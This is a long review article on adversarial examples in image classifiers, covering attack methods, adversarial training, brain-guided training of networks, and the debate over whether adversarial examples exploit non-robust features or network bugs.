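# Adversarial robustness in vision: the right features, or well-separated object manifolds?

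## What are adversarial examples, and what needs explaining?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In computer vision, the input is usually a photograph, and the model is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The change is typically too faint for a person to notice, but a network that labelled the original correctly may put the altered copy in an unrelated category.

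The term "adversarial example" dates from around 2014, when researchers found the effect in deep neural networks, but attacks on classifiers are older. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces them back to 2004, when researchers got e-mails past spam filters by editing the text. The results with images were surprising because very small changes were enough to fool the classifier, whereas a spammer could rewrite the whole message.

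Vision scientists care about this because some of these networks are also the leading models of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas with which primates recognise objects. People still recognise an object after changes that make the networks misclassify it, so the models must lack something that human vision has. Some researchers think the missing element is a reliance on particular visual features, such as shape or coarse detail. Others think it is the way the brain arranges its responses, which they believe keeps different objects easy to tell apart.

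### How small is a small change?

A computer holds an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual format is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, needs only 3,072 per image. With every number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image $x$ is a point in a space with that many axes. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length, which the attacker adds to $x$. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state the two conditions for a successful attack:

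$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and $c^{*}$ is the correct class. The top-ranked class must be wrong, and the perturbation must stay within the budget $\epsilon$. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation's size.

The two most common norms are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single number in the list, and $\ell_2$, the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 attack-resistant models at the standard budgets, which are $\ell_\infty$ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The denominator is 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.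 A budget of 4/255 lets all 150,528 values change at once, each by up to four steps in either direction, which is about 1.6% of the full range, and 8/255 allows about 3.1%.

An $\ell_2$ budget is harder to picture. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts the typical $\ell_2$ distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. A common budget for training robust networks is 3, which lets an attacker shift every value in the image by about two steps out of 255, or turn three black pixels white and leave the rest unchanged. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 rules out turning black pixels white, but it allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 6 if every value changes by the full 4/255. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the budget.

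Neither norm matches how different two images look to people. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a person but can be very far from the original by either measure. Researchers use these norms because they are easy to compute with, and because keeping the change below a small enough limit guarantees that the picture still looks much the same.

### Attacks and what they measure

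The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It reuses the machinery of training. In training, an algorithm works out how the loss (a number for how wrong the network's output is) depends on each of the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower it. In an attack the weights stay fixed. The algorithm works out how the loss depends on each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

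$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which each pixel value should move. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back inside the budget, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point inside the budget. When training on CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

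Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Researchers would like to know the share for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds, but they cannot test every perturbation. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on that share, and a better attack could lower it.

The gap can be large, because PGD sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example. If a network's outputs are extreme enough, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein divided one such network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and the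 attack began to work. A badly chosen step size can also hide a weakness.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that users don't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network, so vanishing gradients cannot block it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in nearly every case, by over ten percentage points for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, now uses it to score models.

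Measured robustness depends on the choice of attack, even for well-trained models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list a robust ImageNet network that keeps 46.5% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255 and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Some of the work that links networks to brains uses PGD alone, including *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which tests seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. Comparisons between networks of one design under one attack can still be informative, but the absolute figures are less reliable.

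### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence is to train on attacked images. For each batch of training images, the algorithm runs an attack such as PGD against the network in its current state, then updates the weights so that the network gives the right labels to the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

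The inner part finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer part finds the weights that minimize the average loss under these perturbations.

They also drew a picture to show why this is harder than ordinary training. A straight line separates two groups of points, and a small square around each point represents every image within the budget. The line may cut through some of the squares even though it separates all the points. A boundary that avoids every square may have to bend a lot, which requires a larger network.

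Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on these images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network reached 45.8% under their hardest PGD attack at 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found a robust accuracy of zero. Results have improved since 2017. The best models in Bunzel's survey, whose newest entries date from 2024, reach robust accuracies of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. On unaltered ImageNet images, robust models still trail ordinary models of the same architecture by 8.5 points on average.

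Adversarial training shows that networks can become much more robust without a change of architecture. But it explains little about human robustness, because it protects only against small perturbations of the kind used in training, and people presumably do not learn to see by studying images optimised to fool them. Gaziv and colleagues, who use such networks as models of human vision, explicitly decline to claim that human robustness arises this way. The equation above also does not show what changes inside a network when the training works.

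### The gap between people and networks

Gaziv and colleagues measured the gap directly. They made perturbations with a standard ImageNet network and showed the altered images for a fifth of a second to online participants, who picked one of nine animal categories. People's answers barely moved, even at an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, ten times the common training budget. A second standard network, trained separately, failed badly on the same images. (Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks are another matter, and do disrupt people's judgements.)

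Any such comparison is asymmetric because an attacker can compute gradients for a network but not for a person. Human robust accuracy in the strict sense is therefore unknown. The experiment shows only that the perturbations that defeat standard networks leave human judgement almost unchanged.

A decade of work has not closed this gap. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, and that CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, is also vulnerable. Newer models that answer questions about images vary a lot in how vulnerable they are. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong answer succeeded over 45% of the time against one small model at the larger budgets, and around 2% of the time against another.

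### Responses as points in a space

Both explanations of the gap concern the processing between the image and the decision. In the primate brain, the ventral stream does this processing. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Studies of human brains often divide the later part of the stream more finely. The recordings Shao and colleagues used for their networks cover seven regions: V1, V2, V4, and the ventral occipital, parahippocampal, lateral occipital and temporal-occipital cortex.

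At each stage of processing, an image evokes responses in many neurons, or in many units of a network. These responses can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron or unit. This point is the image's representation at that stage. In the networks that Shao and colleagues trained, the last stage before the decision has 512 units, so each photograph is represented there by a point $h$ in a 512-dimensional space. Two photographs that evoke similar responses are close together in this space, even if their pixels are very different.

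The decision itself is simple. For each of the 50 categories the network computes a weighted sum of the 512 responses, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the category with the highest sum wins. This is a linear readout. The boundary between categories $j$ and $k$ lies where their sums are equal:

$$(w_j - w_k)\cdot h + (b_j - b_k) = 0$$

That equation describes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space with many dimensions. Neuroscientists also use linear readouts on brain recordings, because they think a downstream neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum.

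An adversarial example differs very little from the original image in pixel space, but the network's layers turn this small difference into a change in representation large enough to cross a decision boundary. A robust network must keep the change in representation small, keep its representations far from the boundary, or do some of both.

### Features or geometry

The feature-based account holds that people and standard networks use different features, where a feature is any pattern in an image that helps to predict the label, from the outline of a cat to a faint grain in its fur. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, including those that a tiny perturbation can reverse, which researchers call non-robust features. On this account, human vision is robust because it relies on better features, which Shao and colleagues call "gold-standard" features. One candidate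 is overall shape. Another is low spatial frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness that survive blurring. A third is the "human channel", a one-octave band of middle frequencies in which noise severely impairs human recognition, though it has little effect at other frequencies. If the account is right, a network that learns to rely on the proper feature should become robust, regardless of its other properties.

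The geometric account starts from all the views of one object. A cup is still a cup when it is shifted, turned or moved closer, but each view evokes a somewhat different response. The set of all these responses is the cup's object manifold. On this account, the ventral stream reshapes manifolds from stage to stage (a process called untangling) until each is compact and a flat boundary can separate it from the others. The account attributes robustness to this arrangement, so the brain need not single out any particular feature to achieve it. Shao and colleagues add that feature preferences would follow anyway. Patterns that differ reliably between objects and stay stable across views of the same object help to separate manifolds, so they gain weight, while fine texture that varies unpredictably loses it. The account still needs to explain why handling shifts and rotations, which are not adversarial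 perturbations, should protect against perturbations that are.

The two accounts may be compatible. A network that relies on stable features will probably form compact manifolds, and no network can form compact manifolds without dropping unstable features. So when robust networks also prefer coarse detail, that fits both accounts. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change one property deliberately and test whether robustness changes too. Shao and colleagues did this with spatial frequencies, found at best modest gains in robustness, and favored the geometric account.

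## Does training a network to match visual cortex make it robust?

Shao and colleagues studied spatial frequencies in networks trained to classify photographs and, at the same time, to reproduce the responses that those photographs evoke in a human brain. This method, called neural guidance, makes networks harder to fool. The reason may be that guided networks acquire the brain's features, as one account of robustness suggests, or its arrangement of responses, as the other does. The training includes no attacked images, so the protection must come from the way the brain responds to ordinary ones.

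### Early attempts with mice and monkeys

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, were among the first to try the idea. They showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. A neuron's response to the same picture varies a lot between showings, so they trained models to predict the responses and used the less noisy predictions instead. For millions of pairs of images, they computed how similar the two predicted responses were. They then trained a network to classify images, with a penalty when the similarity between its own responses to a pair differed from the similarity predicted for the mice. The penalty made the network more resistant to attacks.

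Later work with monkeys raised a doubt about where such benefits come from. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, Federer, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks using recordings from 392 V1 neurons in three macaques. The networks became more accurate and were less affected by wrong labels in the training data. But they improved about as much when random numbers with similar statistics replaced the recordings, as Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) recount in *Monkey upload*. Perhaps any second task of this kind stops a network from fitting its training images too closely, in which case the brain data added nothing.

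The doubt is weaker for adversarial attacks. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, trained one network with macaque V1 recordings and another with a shuffled version. Their accuracy on ordinary images differed by at most 0.4%, but the network trained with the real recordings resisted attacks better. The recordings covered only about a hundred neurons per monkey, and the monkeys were under anaesthesia.

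In work presented in 2023 and described by MIT News in *When computer vision works more like a brain*, Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues turned to IT, at the other end of the ventral stream. They trained a network to classify images while making one of its late layers respond as similarly as possible to neurons in macaque IT. The layer also became a better match for the IT of a second monkey, even on new images, though the training had used no data from that monkey. So the network had learned something general about IT, not just the peculiarities of one animal's recordings. It also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as people. Under attack, it classified more images correctly than a similar-sized network without the neural training, although stronger attacks still fooled it.

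Less precise recordings may help less. Training with human EEG, which measures electrical activity from the scalp, produced limited but consistent gains in robustness (*Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models with human EEG*, 2024).

### Neural guidance with human brain scans

If the ventral stream makes its representations more robust stage by stage, guidance from later regions should help more than guidance from earlier ones. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, tested this prediction with seven regions of the human brain.

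The researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. The scans were made with 7-tesla fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity and uses a much stronger magnet than most hospital scanners. The main results come from one participant's responses to 9,841 different photographs, most of them shown three times. The scan divides the brain into cubes 1.8 millimetres wide, called voxels. The responses of all the voxels in a region form a list of numbers, which the researchers averaged over repeats and compressed to remove noise.

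Training a classifier takes many more images than a person can view in a scanner, so the researchers built a stand-in for each region, called a neural predictor. Each predictor was a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, that learned to predict the region's response to a photograph. The researchers trained it on 8,859 of the photographs and tested it on the other 982. Its predictions correlated with the real responses far better than those of predictors trained on mismatched images and responses, whose correlations were near zero. The researchers then froze the seven predictors and could use them to approximate each region's response to any image.

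The network to be guided was another ResNet-18. Its layers up to the last 512 units form a shared backbone, and two separate layers read those units. One, the task head, produces the category scores. The other, the neural head, tries to reproduce the predictor's output. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(f^{t}(z_i),\, y_i\big) + \alpha\,\big\|f^{n}(z_i) - g(x_i)\big\|_2^2\,\Big]$$

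Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is its label and $z_i$ is the backbone's response to it. The task head is $f^{t}$, the neural head is $f^{n}$, and $g$ is the frozen predictor. The first term is the ordinary classification loss $\ell$. The second is the squared distance between the neural head's output and the predicted brain response, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Because the neural head is a single layer, lowering the second term requires changing the backbone so that a weighted sum of its 512 responses can recover the predicted brain response.

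The networks learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the photographs that subjects viewed in the scanner. The researchers removed the neural head before testing, so the attacks targeted an ordinary classifier.

They also trained four control networks:

| Control | What the neural head learned to match | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (no neural head) | The starting level of robustness |
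| Random | Output of an untrained predictor | Any second task helps |
| V1-shuffle | Predicted V1 response to a different image | Brain-like noise helps |
| TO-shuffle | Predicted TO response to a different image | Brain-like noise helps |

Under PGD attack, all seven guided networks were more robust than the four controls, which were about equally fragile. The gains grew along the stream. V1 and V2 guidance gave the smallest improvements, which were similar in size, and V4 guidance gave a larger one. Guidance from the lateral occipital (LO), ventral occipital (VO) and posterior parahippocampal (PHC) regions improved robustness further, and the temporal-occipital region (TO) gave the largest gain. The shuffled controls used the same predictors as the guided networks and gained nothing, so the benefit depends on pairing each image with its own brain response. Federer and colleagues' noise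 result raised a doubt about accuracy, but that doubt does not extend to robustness here.

The same pattern appeared under four other attacks (AutoAttack, one-step FGSM and two that use the $\ell_2$ norm). It also appeared on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, though the gains were smaller. The researchers then froze the backbones and trained a second network to write captions from their output. The captions held up better under attack when the backbone had guidance from a later region. Guidance from three other participants' brains changed the exact order of the regions, but later regions still helped more than early ones.

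The size of the gain is less certain. Slides for a workshop talk, *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness* (2024), report a maximum "22% accuracy increase". They do not specify the scale, but a backup slide headed "Un-normed results" suggests that the main plots show normalised accuracy, as the plots in the 2024 paper do. Normalised accuracy is accuracy under attack divided by the same network's accuracy on unaltered images. If the 22% is a difference on that scale, and the networks classify, say, 80% of unaltered images correctly, accuracy under attack rises by about 18 percentage points.

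Normalising can also make a network that is worse on ordinary images look more robust. If two networks have accuracies of 80% and 70% on unaltered images and both keep 40% under attack, their normalised scores are 50% and 57%. However, the order of the regions doesn't seem to depend on normalising. Shao and colleagues (2026) summarised robustness as the area under the curve of unnormalised accuracy against attack budget, and it still rose from early to late regions. Results varied little between the five training runs they show for each network.

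### Is it only smoothing?

A network is easier to attack when small changes to the image can sharply increase its loss. Engineers can reduce this sensitivity without using brain data, and neural guidance might be an indirect version of one of their methods.

Shao and colleagues measured the steepest gradient they could find near each image and converted it to a score that is higher for smoother networks. Guided networks were smoother than the controls, and guidance from later regions gave smoother networks, except that V2 scored slightly below V1. They also trained five unguided networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. These networks covered a similar range of smoothness, and the smoother ones were more robust to PGD, so smoothness probably accounts for some of the benefit of guidance.

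But the guided and weight-decay networks differed in other ways. One test used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. The unguided controls mostly classified these images by texture. Guided networks classified them by shape more often, especially when the guidance came from later regions, and the weight-decay networks shifted much less toward shape. The weight-decay networks also closely resembled the unguided ones in which pictures they represented internally as similar, while the guided networks differed from both.

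The third difference is in transfer attacks, in which an attacker makes adversarial examples with one network and tries them on another. When the examples were made with the unguided network, guided networks classified more of them correctly than similarly smooth weight-decay networks did. This is good evidence that guidance changes more than smoothness, but weaker evidence that guided networks are more robust. Adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks, so a network that differs from the network that produced them will resist them better, even if a direct attack could defeat it just as easily.

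### A weaker result for everyday damage

In *Monkey upload*, Jain and colleagues asked whether matching several stages of the brain at once would help more than matching one. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with layers that correspond to V1, V4 and IT, to classify CIFAR-100 images. They also trained each of these layers to match macaque recordings from its own area: 166 neurons in V1, 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT. They then tested the network on 19 common kinds of image damage, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity, but not on adversarial attacks.

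The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a match. They compared three methods over ten training runs each:

- Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) transforms the network's and the brain's responses to make them as correlated as possible. With all three areas, it gave no significant improvement on any of the 19 kinds of damage.
- InfoNCE pulls the network's response to an image towards the brain's response to that image and away from its responses to others. It helped with one, reduced contrast. (The paper's abstract counts two.)
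- VICReg also pulls matching responses together, but keeps the responses varied and limits redundancy among them. It helped with four: contrast, saturation, fog and frost.

DCCA networks trained with real brain data were no better than networks trained without any, but shuffling the brain data made them much worse on every kind of damage. The gap between the real and shuffled versions therefore came from the harm done by mismatched data. This is why a shuffled control is informative only alongside an unguided one, which the human study also had. With VICReg, the guided network beat both the unguided network and its own shuffled version on contrast, fog and frost.

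These modest gains are consistent with the results on attacks, because a network may handle fog well and worst-case perturbations badly, or the reverse. But they show that brain data can fail to help. Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons why Dapello and colleagues had more success with IT, including a deeper network, pretraining on ImageNet, a different measure of similarity, and simpler pictures of single objects, which may evoke more consistent responses. Their own network reached only about 45% accuracy on undamaged images.

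### Possible flaws in the evidence

In the human study, the guided networks learned from the predictors rather than directly from brain recordings. The predictors are also neural networks, and a network can benefit from imitating another network even without brain data. The four controls only partly address this possibility. The random control used an untrained teacher, and the shuffled controls used a trained teacher whose outputs were paired with the wrong images. No control used a trained teacher that gave consistent outputs without any information from the brain.

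The differences between regions are more helpful here. All seven predictors had the same design and learned from the same photographs, so anything a ResNet-18 contributes as a teacher should be about the same for V1 and TO. The macaque IT work also helps because Dapello and colleagues used recordings as targets and still found a gain in robustness.

One complication in interpreting the rise in robustness from V1 to TO is signal quality. In the main participant, about 43% of the variance in TO's responses reflected the image and the rest was noise, compared with 29% to 32% in the other six regions. TO guidance may have worked best partly because TO's data were the least noisy. Shao and colleagues compared signal quality with robustness across all four participants. Cleaner data generally accompanied greater robustness, particularly for later regions, but guidance from V1 and V2 did not produce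 more robustness than guidance from later regions even where V1 and V2 had the better signal. Signal quality could therefore explain why TO guidance worked better than guidance from neighbouring regions, but probably not the gap between early and late regions.

TO is also an odd region to place at the top of the ventral stream, because it responds to motion. Researchers sometimes call it the human MT+ complex. Shao and colleagues included it because it may cover part of a larger area that processes object shape. The evidence supports a difference between early and late visual regions better than it supports a strict ranking of seven stages.

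The results may also depend on where the guidance enters the network. The neural head always reads the last layer before the decision, even when its target is V1. Federer and colleagues found that V1 data helped only when they applied it to early layers, and made networks worse than the baseline when they applied it to later ones. V1 guidance might therefore do better in the human study if it entered earlier. Jain and colleagues matched each area to its own layer, and in their single-area tests with DCCA, only IT gave any significant improvement, on two of the 19 kinds of damage. That weakly supports an advantage for later areas, but the tests did not involve attacks.

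The attack budgets in the comparison across participants were also small, between about 1.8/255 and 2.8/255, compared with the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. The 2026 paper extends the PGD tests to 7/255 and reports prominent differences at 4/255, so the effect is not confined to the weakest attacks. But the networks chose among 50 categories, which is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, and the researchers compared guided networks with undefended ones, not with adversarially trained ones. The results show that brain data make a fragile network less fragile, but they do not show robustness close to that of humans.

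Hidden gradients are a more serious worry, since they have misled researchers in this field before. DiCarlo's group had earlier built VOne models, networks whose first layer imitates V1, and reported that they were more robust. When Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to test seven of these models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, AutoAttack would not run because the models altered or masked the gradients. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier results overestimated the models' robustness. Since AutoAttack did not run, it remains unclear whether the models are robust.

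Neural guidance is less exposed to this problem because it adds nothing in front of the network, and the attacks run on a standard ResNet-18. The advantage also survived AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, and transfer attacks, which don't use the guided network's gradients. The smoothness scores cannot rule the problem out, because a network with extreme outputs, like the one Croce and Hein showed to be less robust than it seemed, also has tiny gradients and would look smooth.

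Hoak and colleagues also looked for a link between brain similarity and robustness across 118 existing networks. They took each network's scores from Brain-Score, a public set of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour, and attacked the networks with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. The neural tests that stood out as predictors of robustness used V1 and V2 responses to textures, although V1 and V2 were the least helpful regions for neural guidance.

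This weak correlation means that a high overall similarity score is a poor predictor of robustness. It doesn't refute the guidance experiments, which change the training of one network design and measure the effect. Networks in a public collection differ in many ways at once, and an average over brain areas can hide the contribution of any one area. If matching the brain protects a network, it must do so through some particular property of the brain's responses that these scores don't isolate.

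## Does robustness come from using the right features?

Neural guidance may protect a network by changing which image patterns it relies on. The feature-based account explains robustness in general this way, and its best evidence comes from experiments without brain data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that non-robust features are widespread in standard image datasets, and that adversarial examples arise because networks learn to rely on them.

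### What makes a feature non-robust

For a task with two classes, Ilyas and colleagues write the label $y$ as +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for furriness, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho$$

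It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$, which means an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

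A made-up example shows why training favours such features. Suppose that a score for an animal's outline averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a score for a faint grain in the image averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both scores are normally distributed, the sign of the outline score correctly classifies 84% of ordinary images, and the sign of the grain score 98%. If an attacker can shift either score by up to 0.2, the outline score is still right 79% of the time, but the grain score is right only about 2% of the time.

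Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for two Gaussian-distributed classes. Vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier measures the gap between classes relative to the spread of the data, so the grain's small gap counts as large. The attacker's perturbation is limited in ordinary distance, so a small perturbation is enough to cross that gap.

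### Filtering out the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the fragility, a network that never learns from them should be robust even without adversarial training. Nobody can list these features to delete them by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same responses as the first image in the robust network's last layer before the decision. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Patterns that the robust network used still matched this label, while patterns left over from the random image matched it only by chance.

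They then trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with attacks measured by the $\ell_2$ norm:

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
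| Ordinary, on images filtered through a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training data made the network partly robust, even though it never trained on an attacked image. It was still far less robust than an adversarially trained network.

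### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other main experiment tests whether the perturbations carry information. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

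When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, they moved every class to the next one on the list, so all the cats became "deer". The new network still got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The stricter version gives stronger evidence because every training picture that looks like a cat has the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would label real cats as deer and get almost everything wrong. To label real deer correctly, the network must have learned patterns from the perturbations and then detected the same patterns in unaltered photographs of deer. If the perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the original network, the new network would have found nothing to detect in real photographs.

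This also explains why adversarial examples made with one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter dataset, and the designs that learned more from it were more vulnerable to adversarial examples made with the original network.

### Bugs or features?

The online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments. The original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), describes two possibilities. In one, adversarial examples exploit bugs, which are directions in image space unrelated to the real categories. In the other, they reverse features that help to classify ordinary images. Better training might remove the bugs, but a network that stops using predictive features has to give up some accuracy or find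 other evidence.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of visible, robust features. To check, Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten simple features that were provably robust to small perturbations. Trained on the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so leakage accounts for part of the 63.3%, and perhaps more than this simple test could detect. Trained on the stricter dataset, it reached 6.8%, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result on the stricter dataset.

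Another objection is that any labels produced by a trained network carry information about that network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. The original team accepted that their result involves the same kind of transfer, but argued that this supports their view, because the new network can learn to classify real images only if what it gets from the first network is useful for real images.

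Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning that they exploit flaws in one network rather than useful features of the data. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it fooled one network but left the answers of ten similar networks correct. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, ordinary PGD examples pushed a newly trained network into the same wrong class 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's examples. A new network also learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's examples. In a repeat of the stricter relabelling experiment, training on them gave 2.5% accuracy on correct labels, compared with 23.7% for PGD examples.

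Bugs can appear even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran built a task in which a classifier had to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, and mislabelled 10% of the training images. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

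Ilyas et al. replied that they had never claimed that features cause all adversarial examples. Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to produce adversarial examples that were purely bugs, while standard attacks exploit features without that term, so features are probably the more common cause in practice. But removing every non-robust feature from a network would still leave the bugs.

Nakkiran also criticised the definition of a non-robust feature. From any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on perturbed ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition, and finding some reveals nothing about the data. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition is too loose, but pointed out that their experiments are stricter. Perturbing a feature built this way changes only its useless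 part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helps with real ones.

### Later tests of the 2019 result

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were similar to the original results, at 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with shifted classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical data.

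Crawford and colleagues also estimated how many adversarial examples are bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights. A perturbation that also shifts the copies' average output probably changes a pattern in the data that all the networks learned, while one that hardly affects the copies exploits a quirk of one network and counts as a bug. With perturbations limited to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network moved the copies less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. At 8/255, the usual limit, only 0.2% did, so bugs matter mostly for very small perturbations. The method may undercount them, though, because networks with the same design and training could share a flaw that doesn't come from the data.

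The robustified dataset held up less well. Crawford and colleagues built their own version, and a network trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8/255. The larger budget explains part of the contrast with 2019. On CIFAR-10 images, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the original test.

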